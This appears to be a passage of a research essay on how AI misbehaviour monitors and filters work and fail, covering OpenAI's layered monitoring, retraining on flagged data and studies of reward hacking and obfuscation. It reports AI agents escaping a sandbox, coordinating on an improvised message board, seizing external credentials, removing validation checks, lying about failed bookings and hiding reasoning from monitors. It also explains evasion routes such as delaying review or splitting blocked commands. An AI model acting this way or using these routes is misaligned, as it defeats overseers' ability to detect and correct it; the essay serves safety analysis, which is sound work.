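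Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI tunes to catch as much as possible, even though this causes many false alarms. Everything they flag goes to layer 1, along with a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. Traffic from OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, goes straight to layer 1.

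If the reviewer flags a case, an agent at layer 2 investigates it. The investigator can read the monitored agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment to check what happened. OpenAI uses one version to look for security incidents that need a response and another to look for behaviour worth studying. For sensitive work, layer 3 compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs, before deciding whether to alert a person. High-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically.

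Much of this monitoring happens during training, but it still belongs with deployment use because the detector's verdicts don't affect the weights. OpenAI leaves a flagged sample's reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training.

The order of the layers explains why OpenAI tunes the probes for high recall. A later layer can discard a false alarm, but it never receives a case that the probes missed, unless the case falls into the random 5%. If the layers make their errors independently, and layer $k$ has recall $r_k$, then the share of misbehaviour that gets through the first three layers to an alert is

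$$r_{\text{total}} = \big[r_0 + 0.05\,(1 - r_0)\big]\, r_1 r_2$$

OpenAI's post gives no detection rates, according to Diario TI, so the rates in this example are assumed. If the probes have 95% recall and each of the next two layers has 90%, multiplying these rates gives a total recall of about 77%. If the false positive rates are 10%, 5% and 10%, the total false positive rate is 0.05%. The whole system would then miss more than any single layer does, but raise far fewer false alarms. Both totals will be higher if the layers tend to flag the same cases.

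Diario TI explains that OpenAI sends on the random 5% because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment. The sample measures common failures well. If the probes miss 1,000 bad runs of some new kind, about 50 of them will reach the reviewer, and OpenAI can estimate the total from the number the reviewer catches. The sample is much less useful for detecting a rare failure. The chance that at least one of $k$ missed runs reaches the reviewer is $1 - 0.95^k$, which is 5% for a single run and first exceeds one half at 14 runs.

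People are the scarcest part of the system, and because of false alarms, OpenAI keeps alerts on around the clock only for its most advanced training runs. Alerts from other work are limited to office hours, and those for internal Codex traffic are off. OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause the work if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

An earlier version of the system had gaps unrelated to the accuracy of its verdicts. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrusted models safely, spent three weeks attacking the version in use until 21 July. Diario TI reports their estimate that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could delay review indefinitely by continuing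 to work. The current version also runs whenever an agent in Codex or a major training run summarises its earlier work to make room for more, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. METR and Redwood did not test these changes.

### The replay of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI expanded the system after an incident in July 2026. Agents running on an internal research model escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity evaluation. They coordinated through a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory, a service OpenAI hosted so models could install software packages. They then ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained credentials there. OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running in those evaluations, so the incident was a failure of coverage and does not measure the monitors'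 recall.

OpenAI had already claimed in its August *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. For the October post, it replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with the new monitors switched on. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. Business Today gives the same figures, but all three outlets are repeating OpenAI's account, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

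The replay is good evidence that the alert would have come early enough to matter. It is weaker evidence of the monitors' recall, because OpenAI strengthened them in response to this incident, so it was not a held-out example. A recording also can't show what the agents would have done if someone had interrupted them.

A live case from September avoids both problems. During a training run, a model used DNS queries (the lookups that turn website names into network addresses) to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. The monitors caught something their designers had not seen happen before. But this is only one success, and it doesn't show how many similar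 events the monitors missed.

### What a filter lets through

Premise 2 is true of any ordinary deployment, yet a filter still changes the mix of outputs that reach the world. With $b$, $r$ and $f$ again standing for the bad share, the recall and the false positive rate, the share of bad outputs among those that pass is

$$\frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are bad ($b$ = 2%), and the filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter blocks 160 of the bad outputs and 98 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Users receive the remaining 9,742 outputs, of which 40 are bad, so the bad share falls from 2% to 0.41%.

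These 40 outputs are not a fair sample of the model's misbehaviour. Suppose that, of the 200 bad outputs, the filter caught all 160 that were openly bad and missed all 40 that were disguised. Disguised cases would then make up a fifth of the misbehaviour before filtering and all of it afterwards. Running the same filter again on the delivered outputs would catch none of these cases, and anyone who studied only those outputs would conclude that the model always disguises its misbehaviour.

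There are still only 40 disguised outputs, although the result looks like that of training against a detector. The filter has removed the others without making the model more inclined to disguise. If $Z$ is the share of outputs that pass, filtering multiplies each passing output's share of the total by $1/Z$. In the example, $Z$ is 0.974, so the factor is 1.03. This factor doesn't grow with use, because each request starts from the same model. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a small preference for disguise can compound from one update to the next.

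### Drawing again until an output passes

Some systems might respond to a block by resampling the model until an output passes. The weights are fixed here too, and the formula above gives the share of delivered outputs that are bad. Resampling is risky when a request nearly always leads the model to misbehave, because each new sample is another chance for a bad reply to get past the filter. Blocking without resampling would stop most of those replies.

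The table compares the two policies for 1,000 requests of each kind, with recall still at 80% and the false positive rate at 1%.

| Kind of request | Bad share of the model's outputs | Bad outputs delivered if the system blocks and stops | Bad outputs delivered if it draws until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 4 | 4 |
| Nearly always leads to misbehaviour | 95% | 190 | 793 |

Drawing again makes almost no difference on ordinary requests, but on the others it delivers more than four times as many bad outputs, even though the filter is just as accurate on each output. A rate of 95% is plausible, since Goodfire found reward hacking, in which a model earns its score without properly doing the task, in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models on three benchmarks for agents.

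A developer who quotes the filter's recall for single outputs will therefore overstate the protection this system provides. The relevant figure is the share of requests that end with the system delivering a bad output. Limiting the number of draws would lower that share, since requests that keep failing are likely to be the ones on which the model nearly always misbehaves.

### An agent that tries again

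If an agent gets an error message when a command is blocked, it can use that information to choose its next attempt instead of trying commands at random. For example, if the filter stopped a command that copied a password file, the agent might split the job into several commands that each look harmless.

Even without any such adaptation, repeated attempts make it more likely that one gets past a filter. If the filter catches each bad attempt with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is $1 - r^n$. With a recall of 90% ($r = 0.9$), that chance is 10% for one attempt and 65% for ten. An agent that learns from the error messages will succeed more often.

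The same repetition also makes the agent more likely to be caught. The chance that all $n$ attempts get past a detector with recall $r$ is only $(1-r)^n$, so a detector with a recall of just 50% would flag at least one of five attempts 97% of the time. It therefore matters a great deal whether a block lets the agent try again or stops the run and brings in a person.

The developer instructions in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* follow the stricter policy. They tell developers not to retry a blocked workflow automatically, and to have the responsible user or operator compare the agent's actions with the intended work. OpenAI's API has no general way to resume a conversation that the monitoring has stopped. But the monitoring runs separately from the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitoring identifies a problem.

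Agents look for ways around obstacles. OpenAI's auditors found models removing validation checks that blocked their progress and trying to cross the boundaries of their isolated environments to recover lost data. This behaviour is a problem for premise 4, but it doesn't refute premise 2, since the weights haven't changed. If the developers measured recall on first attempts, they don't know the recall on attempts that follow a block, and it is probably lower. They can measure it by adding test runs in which the filter has already intervened.

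### An agent that remembers

The argument is harder to apply to agents with persistent memory. Suppose an agent keeps a file of notes that it reads at the start of every task. After a block, it writes that the system rejects a certain command and that a short script has the same effect. The next day, the agent reads the note and uses the script straight away. Its weights are the same, but a single block has changed how it behaves in later runs.

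Over many tasks, such notes could have an effect similar to training, even without gradient updates. The agent keeps the methods that succeeded and drops those that failed, and on some tasks a method's success depends on whether the filter blocks it. This can happen without the agent intending to evade anything. It may regard the block as a technical fault, much as the agent that turned off the security alerts believed it was following instructions.

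Agents can have a shared memory that isn't an official feature of the system. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of the environments where its research models trained, yet the agents in the July incident had a shared message board. Their monitors were off, so the board can't have carried lessons about evading them. If the monitors had been blocking commands, an agent that found a way past them could have posted it there for all the others to use.

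For agents like these, premise 2 must be broadened to require that blocking or flagging leave unchanged everything the model carries from one run to the next, including notes, saved files and messages from other agents. Developers can test this by giving the agent the same tasks with and without its accumulated memory and comparing the filter's recall. If recall is lower with the memory, the agent has adapted to the filter in a way that comparing the weights would not reveal. Developers can also clear the memory after a block, or keep the filter's error messages out of it.

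## How deployment records carry the detector's verdicts into retraining

Clearing an agent's notes is easy, but companies also keep their own records of what their models did, often for years, and train later models on some of those records. This training can make premise 3 false, the premise that no other route carries the detector's verdicts into later weights.

### Four ways a flag can reach the weights

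Suppose a filter blocks a coding assistant's reply because it contains a command that would switch off a customer's security logs. The company stores the conversation along with the flag. Some months later, the engineers preparing the next model's training data could do any of the following:

- drop the conversation from the fine-tuning set
- include it as a negative example, which the model learns to avoid
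- rewrite the reply and include the new version as a positive example
- ignore the flag, but use a reward based on user ratings or task success, which the block has already lowered

A simplified formula for the change in the weights makes these options easier to compare:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i a_i\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the request in conversation $i$, $y_i$ is the reply, and $a_i$ sets how strongly that conversation trains the model to produce the reply. An ordinary fine-tuning example has $a_i = 1$.

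Dropping a conversation sets $a_i$ to 0, so the conversation doesn't affect the weights. If the developers fine-tune an existing model on a few thousand stored conversations, dropping the flagged ones avoids reinforcing bad behaviour but won't remove bad behaviour the model has already learned. The effect is much larger if stored conversations make up most of a new model's training data. Dropping a conversation also removes the user's request, so if the filter flags most conversations about network security, for example, the next model will get little training on that subject.

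Published results differ on how close this kind of selection comes to reinforcement learning. According to *Beyond Correctness* (2025), fine-tuning after discarding incorrect attempts often performs nearly as well as stronger reinforcement learning methods. Chaudhry's counting experiment, described earlier, showed a clear gap.

A negative example has an $a_i$ below 0, which pushes the weights away from producing the flagged reply. This discourages everything that set the reply apart, including the misbehaviour and the signs the detector picked up. A negative example is therefore similar to a penalty in the reward and carries the same risk of obfuscation.

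*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares dropping attempts from training with penalising them. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. The monitor was either an activation probe or a language model acting as a judge. In some runs, they dropped every attempt the monitor flagged. In others, they subtracted from the reward either a fixed penalty or one proportional to the monitor's score. They ran each version with ten random seeds.

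Runs in which the monitor made up more of the reward were less likely to end in cheating (a correlation of −0.65), but in those runs the model also evaded the probe somewhat more. Wong and colleagues measured this evasion by giving the same text to the trained model and the original one, and checking whether the probe's score was lower on the trained model's activations. When they dropped flagged attempts, the score didn't shift, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. With the judge, dropping flagged attempts didn't help. In 40% of the runs with the heaviest proportional penalty, which had twice the weight of the reward for a correct solution, the model ended up giving only incorrect answers.

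The experiment used fresh attempts during reinforcement learning, not stored conversations, and cheating that the monitor missed earned the full reward for passing the tests. Ordinary fine-tuning on stored records doesn't favour misbehaviour in this way, so undetected cheating is less likely to spread. But the results suggest that dropping flagged examples damages a probe less than penalising them does, and is also less effective at stopping the misbehaviour.

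Rewriting replaces $y_i$ with a new reply and gives it a weight of 1. This can have a strong effect because it shows the model a specific alternative for the kind of request that caused the trouble. Whether the effect is good depends mostly on the rewriter. A careful rewriter would remove the command that switches off the logs and explain why. But if the rewriter stops as soon as the detector passes the new version, the same command might still be there, split across several harmless-looking lines, and training on that reply would directly teach the model to disguise it.

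When the reward is a rating or task success, $a_i$ is roughly the conversation's reward minus the average reward. A block lowers $a_i$ by as much as it lowers the reward. The effect can be as strong as an explicit penalty, even if nobody intended it as one. In the earlier coding example, a penalty of 1 for each flag gave average totals of 0.38 for honest work, 0.05 for open cheating and 0.98 for disguised cheating. If there is no penalty but a blocked task counts as a failure, honest work averages 0.39 and the other two totals stay the same.

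The effect of ratings will usually be weaker than this. Users rate replies for many reasons, and an agent may complete a task another way after a block. But this influence is also the easiest to overlook, because the lower ratings would remain in the training data even if an engineer deleted every flag.

### Two rounds of filtering

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 90% of a model's outputs are good, 9% are bad in a way the detector can recognise, and 1% are bad in a way it can't. The detector catches 90% of the detectable kind and never flags a good output. The developers drop everything it flags and train a new model that exactly reproduces the outputs that passed. They then repeat the process with the new model's outputs.

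The detector removes 8.1 of every 100 outputs from the original model. The remaining 91.9 are 90 good outputs, 0.9 detectable bad ones and 1 undetectable bad one. Dividing each of these three numbers by 91.9 gives that type's share of the new model's outputs.

| | Original model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Bad, detectable | 9% | 0.98% | 0.10% |
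| Bad, undetectable | 1% | 1.09% | 1.10% |
| Total misbehaviour | 10% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Recall over all misbehaviour | 81% | 43% | 7% |
| Flags per 10,000 outputs | 810 | 88 | 9 |

In general, if the original shares are $g$ good, $d$ detectable and $u$ undetectable, and the detector catches a fraction $r$ of the detectable kind, then after $k$ rounds

$$\text{misbehaviour} = \frac{d(1-r)^k + u}{g + d(1-r)^k + u}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{r\,d(1-r)^k}{d(1-r)^k + u}$$

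With more rounds, misbehaviour levels off at 1/91, or about 1.1%. The detector still catches 90% of the detectable kind, but recall approaches zero because nearly all the remaining misbehaviour is undetectable.

After two rounds, the model misbehaves about an eighth as often as it did originally, which is a real benefit. Users are also safer if the filter keeps running, because bad outputs that get past it fall from 190 to 111 in every 10,000.

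The fall in recall matters because the developers may keep using the detector to measure how the model behaves. Flags fall by 99%, but misbehaviour falls by only 88%. If the developers still believe that recall is 81%, they will divide the 9 flags by 0.81 and estimate 11 bad outputs in every 10,000, when the actual number is 120. The detector is also much less useful as an alarm. Even repeated misbehaviour, which normally gives a monitor more chances to catch an agent, will go unnoticed if every attempt is of the undetectable kind.

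Developers could avoid the fall in recall by ignoring the flags and training on everything. In the example, this would keep recall at 81% but also leave misbehaviour at 10%. OpenAI takes a similar approach in the monitored training runs described earlier. Deliberately training on caught cases is a separate decision.

### What the example depends on

The recall figures depend on the detector missing the detectable kind of misbehaviour at random. If the detector instead always gave the same verdict on the same output, and the new model reproduced exactly what had passed, the detector would pass all of it again. Recall would drop to zero after one round, and misbehaviour would stay at 2.1% however many more rounds the developers ran.

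Wong and colleagues found that this difference between random and systematic errors matters in practice. They simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. When used as penalties, the simulated monitors matched or outperformed real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, both at preventing cheating and at preserving the model's ability to solve the problems. The model could learn to exploit the real monitors' consistent mistakes, but not random ones.

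The undetectable 1% is also an assumption, though a plausible one. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers built a fine-tuning set from a stronger model's attempts at number puzzles, keeping only those that passed an automatic test. About 1.2% of the 15,599 attempts they kept were cheats. The test checked the answer and was not a misbehaviour detector, but training data is commonly filtered this way.

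The example also assumes no fresh data, which would keep the detector's recall up only if it contained detectable misbehaviour. If half of each new training set is good outputs from another source, misbehaviour falls faster, to 1.0% and then 0.3%, but recall still falls to 43% and then 7%, because the clean data dilutes both kinds of misbehaviour equally. If that half is instead an unfiltered sample with the original mix, recall settles at about 74% and misbehaviour at about 5.8%.

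*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly selecting a model's outputs according to a reward and retraining on them maximises the expected reward. When a filter selects the outputs, the reward is whether an output passes. In the example, the share that passes rises from 91.9% to 99.1% and then 99.9%, which would look like excellent progress to anyone who didn't know that some misbehaviour is undetectable.

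Later work on image generators found the same tendency in practice. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a model retrained on selected images produced more and more aeroplanes, the category the selection favoured. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied users whose tastes change as they see more of a model's output. They show that training only on what these users select amplifies the initial biases until one option dominates, whereas adding enough reference data leads to a single stable outcome. A misbehaviour filter doesn't change by itself, but the preferences of the people who set its threshold might change.

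Rewriting the flagged outputs would give almost the same result as dropping them if the rewriter repaired them all, with misbehaviour falling to 1.9% and recall to 43% after one round. But if one rewrite in five only hid the problem from the detector, undetectable misbehaviour would rise from 1% to 2.6%, total misbehaviour would be 3.5%, and recall would be 23%.

The least realistic assumption is that the new model reproduces exactly what passed the filter, because models generalise from their training data. A model trained on filtered data might learn to behave well in general, which would make even the undetectable misbehaviour rarer. It might also learn things from the data that the filter could not check.

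### Experiments with filtered training data

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested both learning from ratings and filtering in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds. In each round, the latest model talked to simulated users, another language model produced the users' ratings, and the researchers trained on the results. They used KTO, a training method that takes separate lists of good and bad examples, which suits records of thumbs up and thumbs down.

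In one setting, the assistant tried to book something for the user, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about personal problems, and some gave good ratings when the assistant encouraged harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage those users and behave appropriately with the rest, even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

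The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and veto the harmful ones before training. They tried a general prompt, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried adding the vetoed conversations to the list of bad examples, but this was not reliably better than dropping them. These methods often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead began to talk users out of it, which the filter was less likely to veto. For example, it asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

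In the therapy setting, the filter removed much of the harmful material and left borderline cases, yet the trained model was consistently harmful. This contradicts the assumption that a new model only reproduces what passed the filter. Repeatedly rewarding the mildest cases had evidently pushed the model towards more harmful behaviour. GPT-4o-mini was both the filter and the source of most of the harm measurements, so the measurements may also have missed any harmful behaviour that the filter missed.

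The researchers simulated the users and chose settings where they expected trouble. The booking error is still a useful model of a block, because in both cases something outside the assistant's control stops a task, the user can't see why, and an honest explanation may get a poor rating. If developers use those ratings as a reward, the next model may learn to avoid whatever triggers the filter, but it may also learn to hide from users that the filter stopped the task.

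Unwanted habits can also get through a filter that classifies every answer correctly. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini was given coding problems that each included one incorrect test. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for them, and it did so 28% of the time. They collected ten attempts at each problem and kept only the honest solutions. A manual check found two or three cheats that the automatic judge had missed, leaving 146 examples. The researchers then trained the model on these without the instruction that had encouraged cheating.

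The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Cheating decreased when the researchers trained it on the honest solutions with the original instruction still in place. The probable explanation is the reasoning before the solutions. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. The filter checked only the final code, so the model was still learning to think about how to satisfy the tests.

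The same examples raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. But in all of these models, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in. Several readers suggested training on the code alone to confirm that the reasoning was responsible, but the researchers did not do this. They say the effect is almost certainly not why current frontier models cheat.

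The experiment is relevant to deployment records because engineers may well change the instructions when they turn a stored conversation into a training example. For example, a business customer might have told the assistant to close support tickets as fast as possible, by any means. If the assistant considered dishonest shortcuts but then behaved properly, the filter would have nothing to block. Training on that conversation without the customer's instruction could make the next model more likely to think of those shortcuts when nobody has asked for them.

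### Traits that pass through a filter unseen

The filter in that experiment did not use evidence that a person could have found by reading the reasoning. A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that sometimes a reader would find nothing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on what was left. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. This effect, known as subliminal learning, also passed misalignment from misaligned teachers to their students.

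Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They found it when fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model and leaves the original weights fixed. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually disappeared if the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing.

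Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reached a different result with smaller models. They found the effect in Pythia-160M even when they trained all the weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data or designs, though it was much weaker there. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

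Tang and colleagues also looked at what carried the preference by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models they tested. A detector that scores one output at a time can't recognise such a pattern, because each list of numbers is harmless by itself and the preference shows up only in the statistics of thousands of lists.

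Misalignment can pass from teacher to student just as favourite animals can. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give harmful responses, then used them as teachers on harmless prompts. The students became misaligned too, even when each student wrote its own training text and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each word, which left no teacher-written text to filter. Askin and colleagues used LoRA, so the objection from Nief and colleagues may apply to these results. But the paper also cites earlier research on production training, in which removing the episodes of reward hacking from the data did not remove the misalignment that resulted from them.

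Retraining on deployment records is close to the conditions where the effect is strongest, because the next model often comes from the same family as the one that produced the records. It is still unclear how strongly traits would pass between large models trained in the usual way. In these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher models their traits, and a commercial model's faults may be weaker or less consistent. Developers still have some reason to doubt that removing flagged conversations will keep the tendency that produced them out of the next model.

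### Reinforcement learning on live use

Some companies don't wait months before training on deployment records. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on customers' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an updated version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from real use, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the new version before release. In a comparison on live users, the method increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.3% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1%.

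At this speed, two rounds of feedback could take less than half a day. A single update changes the model far less than a round in the filtering example does, but a small influence from a detector could accumulate over many updates.

Cursor reports that discarding bad examples taught its model, Composer, an unintended behaviour. Composer calls tools to do things like read files or run commands, and the developers originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, because it received no negative reward for discarded examples.

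Dropping has the opposite effect in ordinary fine-tuning, where every remaining example pushes the model towards what it contains, so a kind of output that is missing from the data becomes less common. In reinforcement learning, the remaining examples can also push the model away from what they contain. On a hard task, most genuine attempts fail and become less probable. The broken calls are not pushed down in this way, and since the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, they gain some of the probability that the genuine attempts lose.

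The same thing could happen with a misbehaviour detector. If developers dropped every flagged run from reinforcement learning, a model facing a task it would probably fail might learn to misbehave openly enough to trigger the detector. Cursor solved its problem by including the broken calls as negative examples, which was sensible because a program can reliably tell whether a call is valid. For misbehaviour, the same solution would mean penalising the model according to the detector's verdict, which risks obfuscation.

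In a second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. The model learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions instead, because it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. The number of edits fell sharply until the developers noticed and changed the reward. Users' reactions to a filter could similarly lead a model to give up whole kinds of task in which blocks are common.

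Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because users want their work done and will complain if it isn't. This is convincing for failures that users notice, such as code that doesn't run, but less so for failures they can't see, like the failed bookings in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

Both of Cursor's cases are documented leakage in a broad sense, since rules about live data changed a commercial model's behaviour in ways its developers didn't intend, but neither involved a misbehaviour detector. We can only infer that a safety filter's blocks could enter a model through its ratings, although the necessary conditions are ordinary. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to building such a system for code completion, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within 10 seconds. If a filter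 held the suggestion back for longer than that, the system would record a rejection, and training would treat it as the user's opinion of the code.

### What Anthropic's terms allow

In 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products for permission to train on their chats. The change covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not commercial services such as Claude for Work, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* extends the storage period to five years for users who agree, so a flag from one of their conversations could still be available when the company trains a model several generations later.

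Even when a user has refused permission, Anthropic may still train on material that the user has given feedback on or that Anthropic has flagged for safety review, according to the copy of the terms in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service*. The purposes it lists for flagged material are detecting harmful content, enforcing its policies and advancing its safety research. For users who have opted out, the detector therefore helps determine which of their conversations can be used for training.

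The exception for feedback could also carry a filter's effects into training. If a user gives a thumbs down because a filter stopped a harmless reply, the terms allow Anthropic to train on that feedback. The terms only set out what the company may do, and they don't establish that it drops flagged conversations from Claude's training data, uses them as negative examples or adjusts ratings to account for blocked replies.

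### Retraining the detector

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training* says that the company may use flagged conversations to train models for its Safeguards team. An earlier version of Anthropic's terms had a similar exception for its trust and safety team, when the company otherwise trained on users' private chats only if they gave feedback.

If those models are detectors, training them on these conversations is very different from training Claude on them. In the recall function $r(D, \theta, X)$, retraining the detector changes $D$ but not $\theta$. The developers have to measure recall again, but they don't have to worry that Claude has adapted to the new detector.

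This advantage disappears if they then train the model against the improved detector. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a reward model, a model trained to score answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers collected examples of the tricks that had earned undeserved high scores and added about 15,000 pairs of answers to the original 30,000 or so. They then trained a new model against the repaired version. The new model learned to exploit other weaknesses, so its scores kept rising while a separate measure of quality rose and then fell, just as before.

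Wong and colleagues had more success with a probe built from examples of the actual cheating. They fitted it to outputs from three earlier runs that had no monitor, then used it as a penalty. It suppressed cheating in repeats of those runs and in new runs with different random seeds. But in the new runs, the model's activations shifted to lower the probe's score about as much as they had with a less specific probe, so the probe was becoming less reliable while the low rate of cheating hid the problem.

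Even when developers use the retrained detector only in deployment, flagged conversations are incomplete training data because they include none of the old detector's misses. Developers can review them to train a new detector that raises fewer false alarms. But in the two-round example, they could retrain on all 810 flagged outputs from the original model without seeing any misbehaviour of the undetectable kind. To find that, they would need another source, such as user complaints or a random sample of the outputs that passed. If undetectable misbehaviour makes up 1.1% of outputs, a reviewer who could recognise it would have to read about 90 outputs on average to find one case.

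## How detector pressure enters through the training pipeline

A developer that never trains on deployment records can still weaken its detectors. A monitor that reads the chain of thought is useful only if the model writes its plans there. Any training that discourages this will weaken the monitor, even if the monitor has never scored a training example. Premise 3 doesn't cover such cases because it mentions only the deployed detector's verdicts. The developer also has to keep out of training anything else that favours outputs the detector would pass.

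Detector pressure can enter training in at least four ways. A grader may read reasoning it was not supposed to see. Rewards on final outputs may change the reasoning that leads to them, an effect researchers call spillover. A new model may copy the habits of older models whose transcripts it learns from. The model may also learn from its training text that it is being monitored.

### Graders that saw the reasoning

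OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company put no direct optimisation pressure on these two open models' chains of thought, partly so that developers could monitor them. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had failed to follow this practice with some newer models. In parts of their reinforcement learning, the language models that graded their transcripts also had access to the chains of thought.

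A grader that sees the model's reasoning can penalise it without being told to. Suppose a developer asks the grader to rate an answer, and the grader also reads a passage in which the model considers faking a test result. It may rate the answer lower than it would have without the passage. During training, that lower rating acts as a penalty for writing the passage.

OpenAI found the fault when it built a tool to detect this kind of exposure automatically and ran it on past training runs. It showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings and revised the text in response to criticism. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete records of single attempts) for GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model. Redwood could not tell whether this was 1.5% of all the model's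 reinforcement learning or of one portion.

OpenAI had two main reasons to think that the models were still monitorable. It compared graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that could not, and the two kinds agreed about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts. It also tracked its own monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, a related model, and again found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

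Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion, but points out that a rare but important change could escape both checks. In its hypothetical example, the model mentions a misaligned goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. During training, the model learns to leave such goals out of its reasoning. These trajectories are 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 in every million (the review gives 150, apparently through an arithmetic slip).

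Comparing the graders would be too noisy to detect this. Redwood suggests that two blind graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time. At that rate, nobody could detect an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the chain of thought, let alone 0.1%. The monitorability score would not reveal it either if the rest of the model's reasoning stayed as informative as before.

It may seem unlikely that so few trajectories could change a model. Redwood estimates the effect with a simple rule. Let $\varepsilon$ be the standard deviation of the chain of thought's effect on the reward, divided by the standard deviation of the whole reward. Then

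$$N_{\text{effective}} \approx \varepsilon N$$

so training on $N$ trajectories changes the reasoning about as much as training on $\varepsilon N$ trajectories whose reward depends on nothing else. The rule holds for the simplest training algorithms with small steps, and Redwood knows of no strong evidence against it for others. As a rough guess, the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the grader's verdict depended on the reasoning in 1% of the affected 1.5%, that would still be 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks it plausible that even this small fraction exceeds the training in almost all the published research on how fast monitorability declines.

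OpenAI's best answer is a set of experiments in which it deliberately graded chains of thought. All but one of them applied this pressure to more samples than the training of any affected model had, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI examined did not change. Redwood finds this compelling for those properties, including how confident the reasoning sounded. But the experiments did not check whether a model stops making rare admissions of bad motives, which might happen much sooner than a change in its general tone.

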